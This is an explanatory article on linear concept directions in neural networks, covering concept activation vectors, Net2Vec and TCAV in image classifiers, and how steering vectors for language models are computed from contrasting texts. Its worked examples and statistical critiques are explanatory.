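# Concept activation vectors in image classifiers and steering vectors in language models: how well linear concept directions hold up

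## Concept directions in image classifiers and language models

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's internal activations that is meant to represent something a person can name, such as stripes, the French language or honesty. Researchers compute these vectors from contrasting examples, such as pictures with and without stripes, or the same sentences in French and English. They use the vectors to test whether the network represents the concept, to estimate how much the concept affects the output, or to steer the output toward or away from it.

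Much of the work on concept directions began with image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a class such as "zebra". The best-known kind of concept direction in these classifiers is the concept activation vector (CAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). In language models, which predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, the main kinds are probe directions and steering vectors. In both fields, the aim is to relate the long lists of numbers inside a network to the concepts people think in. Kim and colleagues describe an interpretation as a function from the model's vector space to a space of human concepts, and they take the simple case in which that function is linear.

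The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks often represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. A large share of the papers they classified assume the hypothesis to justify a linear tool and do not test it.

### Activations as vectors

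A neural network computes its output in steps called layers, each of which takes numbers from earlier layers and produces new ones. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Listed in a fixed order, they form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number.

In a convolutional image classifier, these numbers are arranged spatially. The network runs the same pattern detectors at every position in the picture, and each detector, or channel, yields one number per position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures the result as a cube, with two axes for position and one for channel. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists the layer sizes for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. Near the end of that network, the cube measures 7 × 7 × 2,048, which is 100,352 numbers for a single photograph.

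Researchers turn this block into a vector in different ways. Kim and colleagues flatten it, giving every channel at every position its own dimension. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) average each channel over all positions when they classify whole images, which would leave 2,048 numbers in the ResNet-50 example. Flattening puts stripes at the top left and stripes at the bottom right in different dimensions, so a direction computed from flattened vectors can reflect where the stripes happened to be in the example photographs, information that averaging removes.

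*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The rotated layer supports exactly the same classifications as the original, but the number of distinct nameable concepts that matched a single unit fell by 80 percent. In that network, then, individual channels match more concepts than random directions do. Fong and Vedaldi argue for looking beyond single channels because a network usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a complex scene. The image collection that both teams used has 1,197 labelled concepts, compared with AlexNet's 256 channels. At least some concepts must therefore rely on a weighted combination of several channels, which is a direction in the layer's activation space.

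A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, instead handles a text as a row of tokens and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token) and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A text of twenty tokens gives twenty such vectors after every layer, so anyone computing a concept direction has to choose a layer and either choose one token position or combine several.

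Every layer reads from the residual stream through a linear map and writes to it by addition. Rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would therefore leave the model's behavior unchanged. No single coordinate is special in the way AlexNet's channels seem to be, so directions are the natural thing to study. Because layers write by addition, a researcher who adds a vector to the stream performs the same kind of operation as the layers themselves.

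*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that a hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept it encodes. If that is right, adding the vector for French to a hidden state makes the state encode French. The architecture guarantees only that the layers' outputs are added together, and whether the sum also splits into concepts a person would recognize is an empirical question.

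### Linear classifiers and their normals

Many concept directions come from a linear classifier. For example, in a layer with only two activations, a₁ and a₂, each image is a point on a plane. Photographs of striped things (the concept set) might cluster around (4, 3), and random photographs (the negative set) around (1, 1). A linear classifier draws a straight line between the two clusters and counts everything on one side as striped. Training finds a line that leaves few points on the wrong side and keeps those points close to the line.

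Suppose the line is a₁ + 2a₂ = 6.5. The classifier's score for an image is then a₁ + 2a₂ − 6.5, which is 3.5 at the centre of the striped cluster and −3.5 at the centre of the random one. The weights (1, 2) form a vector called the normal, which is perpendicular to the line and points to the striped side. Moving a dot along the normal raises the score more than moving it the same distance in any other direction, while moving it parallel to the line doesn't change the score. Adding the normal to the dot for a random image at (1, 1) moves it to (2, 3), on the striped side.

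With thousands of activations, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The linear classifier still multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. The list of weights is the normal to the boundary. When the boundary separates a concept set from a negative set, this normal is the CAV.

A concept direction can also be found with less computation by subtracting the average activation of the negative set from that of the concept set. In the example, this difference of means is (3, 2). It also points from the random dots towards the striped ones, but lies about 30 degrees from the classifier's arrow. The two directions differ when the dots are more spread out horizontally than vertically, because a trained classifier gives less weight to the noisier axis and subtraction does not account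 for the noise. Both directions separate the clusters, so the example does not establish which one is the direction of stripes.

The examples constrain the boundary less as the number of dimensions grows. Kim and colleagues report that 30 pictures per concept were enough in some cases, but a flattened layer can have thousands of times that many activations. With so few points in so many dimensions, many different boundaries separate them perfectly. Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of photographs produces a boundary, so finding a direction is not enough to show that it is meaningful.

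### Three claims about a direction

At least three different things might be true of a direction labelled "stripes" or "French", and the literature often conflates them.

The most modest claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a classifier can read it from the activations. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's frozen activations to predict a label. Alain and Bengio, who used linear probes on image classifiers, compare them to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because they measure the network without affecting it. They use a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw code to show that information can be present but hard to use. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the picture would help a person who needed to escape the lion. A linear probe tests whether a layer represents the concept in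 an easily readable form, so when the probe fails, the information may still be there in another form.

How well a linear probe works also depends on how the concept is defined. Lee's survey describes a 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and others on a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for distinguishing black stones from white reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the stones on the same boards as "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy reached 99 percent at the fourth layer. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, layer, concept and data.

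A stronger claim is that the model's output depends on the concept. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, from input to activations, from its use, from activations to output. Probes give evidence only about formation, so they can detect information that no later layer uses. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason, because a direction labeled with one concept can also carry a second, correlated concept. This is called entanglement. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of a body of text in which the French passages are disproportionately about men. A probe for French can include maleness in its direction without losing accuracy.

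Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is used to judge whether a classifier uses a concept. Its score is the share of a class's images, such as zebras, for which a small step along the CAV raises the output for that class. Unlike a probe, TCAV also involves the layers after the one where the CAV is computed. But the CAV is labeled "stripes" because of the photographs used to compute it. If most of those photographs also showed grassland, a high score for zebras might be partly due to the grass. A claim that the classifier uses stripes therefore requires both that the CAV represents stripes and that the output responds to it.

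Another claim, made for steering vectors, is that adding the direction changes the model's behaviour in the intended way. A researcher adds the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations while the model runs, and examines the output. Park and colleagues also require that the vector leave other concepts unchanged. An English-to-French vector should switch the language of the output, but it would fail if it also made every character male.

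Successful steering does not prove that the model uses the concept, although Lee and colleagues do define use through an intervention on the activations. A large added vector may change the output by pushing the activations to values that no normal input produces, which reveals little about how the model handles normal inputs. Steering may also fail even when the output ordinarily depends on the concept. A small step along the direction would reveal that dependence, but a step large enough to be useful may garble the text or change a correlated concept as well. A TCAV score is based on the slope at the current activations, which is often a poor guide to the effect of a large steering step.

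Park and colleagues distinguish three senses of "linear representation" (a shared direction among word pairs, a linear probe, and a steering vector). They note that it is not clear in advance how the three are related, then prove connections between them under stated assumptions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists differences between paired examples, steering results and linear probes as support for one hypothesis, whereas *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) holds that there is a family of hypotheses. The second view is safer for weighing evidence, because a good result for a probe may add no support for the claim about steering.

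### From word vectors to steering

The idea of meaningful directions is older than both CAVs and steering vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and others found that the vectors a language model had learned for single words supported a kind of arithmetic: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75 percent on analogy tests of this sort but below 30 percent on a larger and more varied test from 2016. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) traces the linear subspace hypothesis to 2016 work by Tolga Bolukbasi and others. This hypothesis holds that all of a language model's information about a concept sits in one linear subspace. Alain and Bengio's probes for image classifiers also date from 2016.

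Vision researchers then led this work for a while. In 2017, Network Dissection attached concept labels to single channels. TCAV, later that year, and Net2Vec, in 2018, used directions instead. In the TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues credit the word vectors, the probes and Network Dissection as influences. Researchers were also probing language models during this period. In 2019, for example, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning used a linear probe to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. In 2023, Alexander Turner and others presented activation addition, which steers a language model by adding a vector to its activations. Representation engineering, a broader programme for reading and controlling models through their activations, dates from the same year. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes it as built on the linear representation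 hypothesis.

Researchers have recognized the connection between the two fields. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025), for example, lists TCAV alongside Alain and Bengio's probes and the probing of language models. But the TCAV score itself was adopted much less widely than the idea of a direction, and Li notes in *Detecting Concepts* that the method has seen relatively little application to text. Language-model researchers mostly pursued the more ambitious goal of controlling what the model writes, while still defining a concept by a handful of examples.

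The three claims still need to be assessed separately for images and language: how far concepts can be decoded, how far models use them, and how far adding a direction has the effect its label implies. TCAV also attracted critics. Steering vectors are built in basically the same way, which raises the question of whether those critics had already described the failures researchers later found in language models.

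## How Net2Vec and TCAV find concepts in image classifiers

Concept directions in image classifiers grew out of attempts to identify what a network's individual filters detect. Each filter is a pattern detector that produces one channel of activations. If each filter responded to only one concept, such as dogs or wheels, a list of those concepts would describe the layer, and researchers would not need directions. Network Dissection produced such lists automatically, and Net2Vec measured how much they left out.

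### One label for each filter

Bau and colleagues needed many images with known contents so that they could label filters without asking people to inspect each filter. They merged five existing datasets into one called Broden, which has more than 60,000 images. Most of its labels apply to single pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a dark pixel on a cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. The labels include 584 objects and 234 object parts, but only 47 textures and 11 colours.

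For each image, a filter produces a coarse grid of numbers, one per position. Bau and colleagues set a threshold for each filter that only 0.5 percent of its values, across all positions in all images, exceed. They then enlarged each grid to the size of its image and kept the pixels above the threshold as a mask, which marks where the filter responds most strongly.

Bau and colleagues compared this mask with the labelled region for a concept by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If the filter's mask covers 100 pixels, the dog covers 200 and they share 60, the IoU is 60/240, or 0.25. They summed the shared areas and the combined areas over the whole collection before dividing. A filter counted as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04, and each filter received only its best-scoring label. This threshold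 is low, since two regions of equal size exceed it if they share more than about 8 percent of their area. They found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

Paid raters also checked the labels. For each filter, they looked at 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters agreed on a human-written description for 194 of the 256 filters. For those filters, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, while a second group accepted 91 percent of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 82 percent for the human descriptions but 37 percent for the automatic labels, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early filters detect.

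Both the labels and the human check rely on each filter's strongest responses, so they show what a filter detects when it is most active. They provide little evidence of whether it responds to most examples of a concept, such as dogs. Fong and Vedaldi's counting argument establishes that some concepts must share filters, but not how much a single-filter label misses. They designed Net2Vec to measure this.

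### Net2Vec step by step

Net2Vec keeps Network Dissection's images, 0.005 threshold and IoU score, but replaces the single filter with a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer. Fong and Vedaldi applied it to segmentation and classification. In segmentation, the combination must mark which pixels belong to a concept, which requires pixel labels, available for 682 Broden concepts. In classification, it must only detect whether the concept appears anywhere in the image, so they could use 1,189 concepts.

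For segmentation, Fong and Vedaldi run a picture through the frozen network and threshold every filter's grid, so that each filter either fires or doesn't at each position. They multiply each filter's 1 or 0 by a learned weight and add the results. A sigmoid, the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

M(x) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

Here Aₖ(x) is filter k's activation at a given position in picture x, Tₖ is its threshold, and wₖ is its weight for the concept. The bracket equals 1 if the filter fires and 0 otherwise. A position belongs to the predicted mask when M exceeds one half, that is, when the weighted sum is positive. If only two filters fire at a position, with weights 0.8 and −0.5, the sum is 0.3 and the position counts as part of the concept.

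Training adjusts the weights to make the predicted masks match the labelled ones, pixel by pixel. For small objects, an empty mask would get nearly all the pixels right, so Fong and Vedaldi weight the errors according to the average size of the concept. They score the masks by IoU on held-out images.

A single filter is a special case of the formula, with a weight of 1 for that filter and 0 for the others, so the comparison is fair. Fong and Vedaldi also choose the best single filter on the training images and score it on the held-out ones, whereas Bau and colleagues used the same images for both.

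The classification version drops the thresholds. It averages each filter's activations over all positions, takes a weighted sum of the averages, adds a constant and applies the sigmoid. This is a linear classifier, so its weight vector is normal to the decision boundary, just like a CAV. The segmentation weights differ slightly because they combine thresholded responses, which ignore how far a filter's activation exceeds its threshold.

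### How many filters a concept takes

On average, combinations of filters beat the best single filter on both tasks and in every layer of AlexNet. The gain reached a factor of four for some colours, which is surprising for such simple concepts. Combining filters improved the results five- to sixfold in networks trained without human labels, for example by predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, and two- to fourfold in networks trained on labelled images. Fong and Vedaldi infer that the networks trained without labels spread Broden's concepts over more filters.

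In the last convolutional layer, learned weights matched or beat the best single filter for 75.7 percent of concepts in segmentation and 88.1 percent in classification. The weights can be set to use only that filter, so when they did worse, the cause must be the training and not the representation. Consistent with this, 103 of the 133 concepts that failed in classification at that layer had at most 20 positive training examples, and many of the segmentation failures were objects that fill less than 1 percent of the image.

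Fong and Vedaldi tested how many filters a concept needs by keeping only those with the largest weights, retraining on them, and varying their number. Segmentation in the last convolutional layer peaked at about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, most categories stopped improving by about 50 filters, and scenes by about 15. These numbers also depend on the training. Scores for parts and materials fell when more filters were available, even though training could have given the extra ones a weight of zero. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop to unstable learning. The peak at 8 therefore probably reflects how many filters the procedure could handle for small, difficult regions. Colours peaked at 128 filters, half the layer, which is stronger evidence that a few filters can't capture them.

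A single filter can also represent several concepts. About 15 percent of the filters in AlexNet's first layer were each the best single filter for segmenting 20 or more concepts, while many filters in the later layers were not the best for any. Filter 66 in the last convolutional layer responded to the torsos of sheep, cows and horses. Labeling it "sheep" would be defensible under Network Dissection's rule but misleading.

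Fong and Vedaldi then scored individual pictures. The best single filter for "dog" had an IoU of exactly zero on many pictures of dogs, often because its activation didn't cross the threshold at any position. They sorted the remaining pictures by score and displayed one from each tenth of the range. The learned combination gave recognizable masks for dogs and aeroplanes even in most of the low-scoring pictures, while the single filter did so only near the top of the range. The usual way to present a filter, showing the images that activate it most, would have hidden this difference.

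From the third layer on, for about 80 percent of concepts, filters that had a high IoU on their own also tended to receive large positive weights in the concept's direction. A filter's label is therefore often a reasonable description of part of a direction.

### Comparing and adding concept directions

Fong and Vedaldi treated each concept's list of weights as an embedding, like a word vector. They scaled every vector to length 1 and compared pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73) when the weights were learned for segmentation, and "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65) when they were learned for classification.

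Both cases used the same network, layer, image collection and word, and differed only in the training task. A segmentation direction has to pick out the dog's pixels, which look similar to a cat's. A classification direction can use anything that tends to appear in the same pictures as a dog, such as its paws. The closest neighbours of "bedroom" in classification were "headboard" at 0.90 and "bed" at 0.85, so a direction labelled "bedroom" is hard to tell apart from one for beds. This is the entanglement described earlier, and it occurs here because bedrooms contain beds.

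Fong and Vedaldi also tried the kind of arithmetic used on word vectors. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came closest to "sky", "tree" minus "wood" came closest to "plant" and then "flower", and "person" minus "torso" gave "foot" and "hand". These rankings are sensible, but some of the similarities are small, such as 0.17 for "sky" and 0.12 for "foot". Among 682 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, the one closest to any given vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.2. The support for the analogies is therefore that the right word ranked first in a handful of published examples, not that the vectors matched closely.

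Directions from two networks cannot be compared number by number, because filter 12 in one network does not correspond to filter 12 in another. Fong and Vedaldi instead computed a table of similarities between all pairs of concepts for each network, then measured the distance between tables. They included tables from Word2Vec, a set of word vectors learned from text, and WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. The tables from classification directions were closer to these two than the tables from segmentation directions were. This may again reflect co-occurrence, since word vectors are also learned from which words appear together.

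All of Net2Vec's results concern whether a concept is decodable. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to test whether the network also uses it.

### The TCAV procedure

TCAV begins with a set of concept examples that the user collects, so the concept need not be in Broden's vocabulary or among the classes the network learned. Kim and colleagues took some concepts from Broden and others from a search engine. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the Captum software library, uses 120 pictures each for the striped, zigzagged and dotted textures, and several random sets of the same size as negatives.

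The user runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and Kim and colleagues scale this vector to length 1. According to Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the original code uses a linear support vector machine by default and also offers logistic regression. They found that the various ways of computing a CAV, including a simple difference of means, gave very similar vectors in practice.

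The next step concerns the part of the network after the chosen layer. Call it h. It takes the layer's activations and returns the logit for one class, which is the raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. For a given zebra photograph x with activations f(x), the gradient of h lists how fast the zebra logit rises as each activation increases. The dot product of that gradient with the CAV v is the directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity:

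S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

It is the slope of the zebra logit for a very small step in the direction of stripes. The TCAV score for the class is the share of its images with a positive slope:

TCAV score = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

A score near 1 means that a small step towards the concept raises the logit for almost every zebra image, and a score near 0 means that it does so for almost none. A score around 0.5 indicates no consistent effect.

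### A worked example

The table shows an example with a layer of two activations, a CAV of (1, 0) and five images of the class. It gives the gradient for each image and the dot product of that gradient with the CAV. The last two columns give the dot products after the CAV is tilted by 5 degrees in either direction, as might happen with a different choice of random pictures.

| Image | Gradient | CAV (1, 0) | Tilted +5° | Tilted −5° |
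|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, −1) | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 2 | (0.2, 3) | 0.2 | 0.46 | −0.06 |
| 3 | (−0.1, 2) | −0.1 | 0.07 | −0.27 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | (0.3, −2) | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| TCAV score | | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

With the original CAV, four of the five products are positive, so the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the signs of the products, so it would still be 0.8 if the four positive products were 0.001 and the negative one were −10, although the average effect of the concept would then be strongly negative.

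The gradients in the example are much larger along the second axis. A concept with the CAV (0, 1) would have the products −1, 3, 2, 0 and −2. Only two of the five are positive, so its score is 0.4. The class's logit depends far more on this concept than on the one that scored 0.8, but a ranking by TCAV score would put it lower because the direction of its effect varies more from image to image.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the score uses only the sign of each slope and that one could use the size instead. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, explain the choice by the slopes' lack of a natural scale. A steep slope at one point also does not show how far the output would move. Schrouff and colleagues note that the same step along the concept might take the prediction from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging the slopes would keep some of the information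 that the sign discards, but it would still not measure how much a concept contributed to a prediction.

The tilted columns show that using only the sign also makes the score sensitive to small changes in the concept direction. A 5-degree tilt one way makes the product for image 3 positive and raises the score to 1.0. The same tilt the other way makes the product for image 2 negative and lowers the score to 0.6. The products for the other three images keep their signs in both cases.

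### Retrained CAVs and the significance test

Because even random images give a CAV, Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They keep the concept set fixed and retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images. A meaningful concept should give similar TCAV scores across the runs. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the scatter of the scores would explain, and they discard concepts that fail. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold to allow for multiple tests.

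Their released code instead compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which separate one random set of pictures from another. Schrouff and colleagues report this in a footnote, after consulting the TCAV team. In principle, both baselines have an average of 0.5, because swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1. But the scores of random CAVs can be widely scattered around that average. In the layer just before the output, for example, the logit is a fixed weighted sum of the activations, so every image has the same gradient and any single CAV scores either 0 or 1. Comparing a concept with random CAVs takes this scatter into account, unlike comparing it with a constant 0.5.

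Whether an average score differs significantly from 0.5 also depends on the number of runs. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 over 500 runs is significantly different, though a difference that small would hardly interest anyone studying the network. The usage example in Kim and colleagues' instructions for the code sets the number of random experiments to only 2, presumably to show the syntax, but anyone who copied it would be running a very weak test.

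Both versions share a weakness because they keep the concept set fixed. If a user chose one arbitrary batch of photographs as the "concept" and trained a CAV against each of 500 other batches, all 500 CAVs would reflect the quirks of that one batch, perhaps an excess of beach scenes. Their scores would therefore tend to shift in the same direction. The t-test treats the scores as 500 independent results, so a meaningless concept could pass. A stricter control would repeat this process with many arbitrary batches as the "concept" and check whether the real concept's scores stand out from theirs.

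Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much retraining changes the results. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that doubling the number of random pictures halves the variance of a CAV, and they confirmed this for images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. In most of their settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant however many pictures they added. They attribute this to borderline images, like images 2 and 3 in the example, whose slopes are so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV flips the slope's sign and changes whether the image counts toward the score. For a stable score, they recommend spreading the random pictures over several runs and averaging the results.

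In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute that advice and replace the hard vote with a soft one. Their recommended version divides each slope by its sampling uncertainty, then uses a smooth curve to convert the result to a number between 0 and 1. A slope of zero counts as one half, while a slope many times its uncertainty counts as nearly 1 if positive and nearly 0 if negative. In the example, if sampling gave the CAV's second coordinate a standard deviation of 0.1, the two tilted CAVs would score about 0.70 and 0.86 instead of 0.6 and 1.0. Schnoor and colleagues show that, if the sampling noise is normally distributed, a soft score with a suitably chosen curve has the same average as the multi-run score and no more variance. The soft score needs only one CAV, trained on all the available pictures.

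Both papers give the same cause for the instability, and averaging over runs is still sensible for anyone who keeps the original hard vote. The soft vote measures confidence in the sign of an effect, not how large the effect is, so a tiny effect gets a score close to 1 if there are enough pictures to estimate it precisely.

### Relative CAVs

Random photographs are a convenient but crude contrast. Pictures of striped fabric differ from them in being striped, but also in being flat, close-up and free of objects, so a CAV trained on this contrast may combine all of these features. Kim and colleagues observed that CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular, as one would expect if they share such features.

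Kim and colleagues address this with relative CAVs, which contrast a concept with related concepts. For stripes, the negative set consists of dotted and meshed textures, so the classifier can no longer succeed by recognizing a close-up of a texture. They used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including the one on zebras.

Relative CAVs support a narrower conclusion. A high score for stripes relative to dots and meshes means that stripes favour "zebra" more than the alternatives do, but the network might depend very little on any of them. When only two concepts are compared, their CAVs point in opposite directions, so one of the two will nearly always look important. If brown hair scores 0.8 against black hair, then black hair scores 0.2 against brown (unless some slopes are exactly zero).

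### What Kim and colleagues found

Kim and colleagues checked their CAVs by eye before using them. They first took pictures that were not used to train a CAV and sorted them by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV. The three images of stripes closest to a "CEO" CAV were pinstripes, and the three images of neckties closest to a "model women" CAV all showed women.

These CAVs clearly picked up something related to their labels. The pinstripes also show how loosely a label can fit, since the "CEO" direction partly represents the cloth of a business suit. Kim and colleagues suggest sorting images this way to expose biases in the pictures that define a concept. Sorting is weaker evidence that a CAV represents the intended concept, because it shows only the extremes of the ranking. Fong and Vedaldi criticized displays of single filters for the same reason.

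The other check was activation maximisation, in which an optimiser starts from a random image and changes the pixels to push the activations as far as possible along the CAV. The CAVs for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies gave patterns that Kim and colleagues found recognizable. Both checks are weakened because people find meaning in many directions. Fong and Vedaldi cite a 2013 result by Christian Szegedy and others, who found that the real image patches that most activated random combinations of filters also looked coherent. A convincing check would have shown viewers the patterns for random CAVs alongside those for the concept CAVs.

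The main results came from GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers from the mid-2010s. Many matched common sense. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and the Siberian husky concept for dogsleds. In one layer of GoogLeNet, some CAVs for "dotted" also gave high scores for zebras. The significance test removed these, and among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important texture for zebras.

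TCAV scored "arms" higher than the other concepts for dumbbells. This quantified an association that researchers had seen signs of in 2015, when images optimised for a network's dumbbell class came out with an arm attached. Although neither network tested with TCAV had a class for race or gender, TCAV linked ping-pong balls to a particular race, as an earlier study of the network's errors had suggested, and found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron".

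These plausible findings made TCAV well known, but nearly all of them either confirmed what people already believed or agreed with an earlier observation. That made them a weak test of whether TCAV is accurate or just tends to return plausible answers. The apron result in particular could reflect entanglement. If the network had learned that aprons go with kitchens, and the pictures of women included more kitchens, the score could be just as high. Kim and colleagues did run one experiment with a known answer, using photographs with captions written into them, but nobody knew what the network had learned about aprons.

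## How concept directions in language models are computed and added

TCAV measures how a network's output responds to a concept without changing its activations. Most work on steering language models computes a direction in a similar way, then adds it to the activations as the model generates text. These steering methods differ mainly in which texts they contrast and where in the model they take the activations from.

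### Directions from contrasting texts

The construction closest to TCAV uses the weights of a probe. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, used it to make Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta, write less toxic text. They prompted the model for toxic and non-toxic passages and recorded the activations at every layer. At each layer they trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. For an activation vector e, it estimates the probability of toxic output as

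P(e) = σ(w · e + b)

where σ is the sigmoid, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The concept direction is w divided by its own length. This is a CAV exactly as Kim and colleagues defined it, computed from about 100 pairs of prompts instead of photographs.

Labeling text examples raises a problem that labeling photographs doesn't, because the model's answer may not match the prompt. If a prompt asks for an insult and the model declines, it is unclear whether the activations belong in the toxic set. Zhang and colleagues tried labeling the activations by the prompt, and also tried keeping only the prompts whose answers turned out as intended.

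Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, use a difference of means instead. (Many papers cite this work as Rimsky and colleagues, after the first author's earlier surname.) Each of their contrast pairs is one multiple-choice question written out twice, ending once with the answer letter that matches a behaviour and once with the other letter. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes from developers, one question asks whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang. The positive text ends with the letter for "yes" and the negative text with the letter for "no". With a(p, c) for the activations at the answer letter c after question p, the steering vector is

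v = (1/n) Σ [ a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋) ]

where the sum runs over all n questions. The average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two averages, so the arithmetic is the same as for unpaired examples. Pairing helps because it puts the same questions on both sides, which means that the concept set and the negative set cannot differ in topic or length.

The paired texts still differ in their answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separate by whether the text ends in "A" or "B", but separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. The letter's effect cancels out of the average only if "A" is the answer that matches the behaviour in about half the pairs.

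Activation addition needs only one pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", or those for a blank prompt from those for "weddings". If the prompts differ in token length, they pad the shorter one, then subtract position by position to get one vector per token.

"Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment but also in every other way the model distinguishes the two words, and with a single pair these other differences don't average out. Panickssery and colleagues say they use hundreds of pairs because of this noise. Turner and colleagues also report that they tried contrast pairs until they found ones that worked. Selecting vectors for their effect on the text is reasonable for steering, but it provides little assurance that a vector isolates the concept in its label.

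A method from *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) falls between the two. It takes the activations at the last token of "Tell me about" followed by the concept, subtracts the average for a fixed pool of unrelated words put in the same sentence in place of the concept, and scales the result to length 1. It still uses only one example of the concept, but it doesn't depend on the choice of a single opposite.

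### Principal components, attention heads and optimised vectors

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) also begin with paired differences, but they use principal component analysis instead of simple averaging. This finds the direction along which the differences vary most, called the first principal component. For a concept such as truthfulness, they ask the model to consider how much of it a text contains and record the activations at the last token. For a behaviour such as honesty, they run the same responses under a prompt that calls for the behaviour and a reference prompt that does not, and record the activations at each response token. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

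For behaviours, they reverse the sign of every second difference before the analysis. A small example suggests why. Suppose four pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1). All four have the same first coordinate, and the second is noise. Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the average, here (3, 0), which removes what the pairs have in common. The remainder varies only along the second axis, so the first principal component captures only noise. With every second sign reversed, the differences are (3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). Their average is zero and they vary mostly along the first axis, so the first principal component matches the direction of the difference of means.

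The method returns whatever varies most between the paired texts, whether or not that is the concept. Zou and colleagues found that it works best when the two texts differ only in the concept. They call their approach unsupervised because the analysis uses no labels. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so labels are still useful for determining which direction along it means more honesty. In one experiment, they used 25 labelled examples to choose the sign and the best layer.

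"Representation Engineering" also proposes a contrast vector, computed separately for each input by running the input through the model with two opposing prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. This was more effective than a fixed direction, but it requires extra computation for every input. Because the vector changes with the input, it also can't be interpreted simply as a single direction that represents honesty everywhere.

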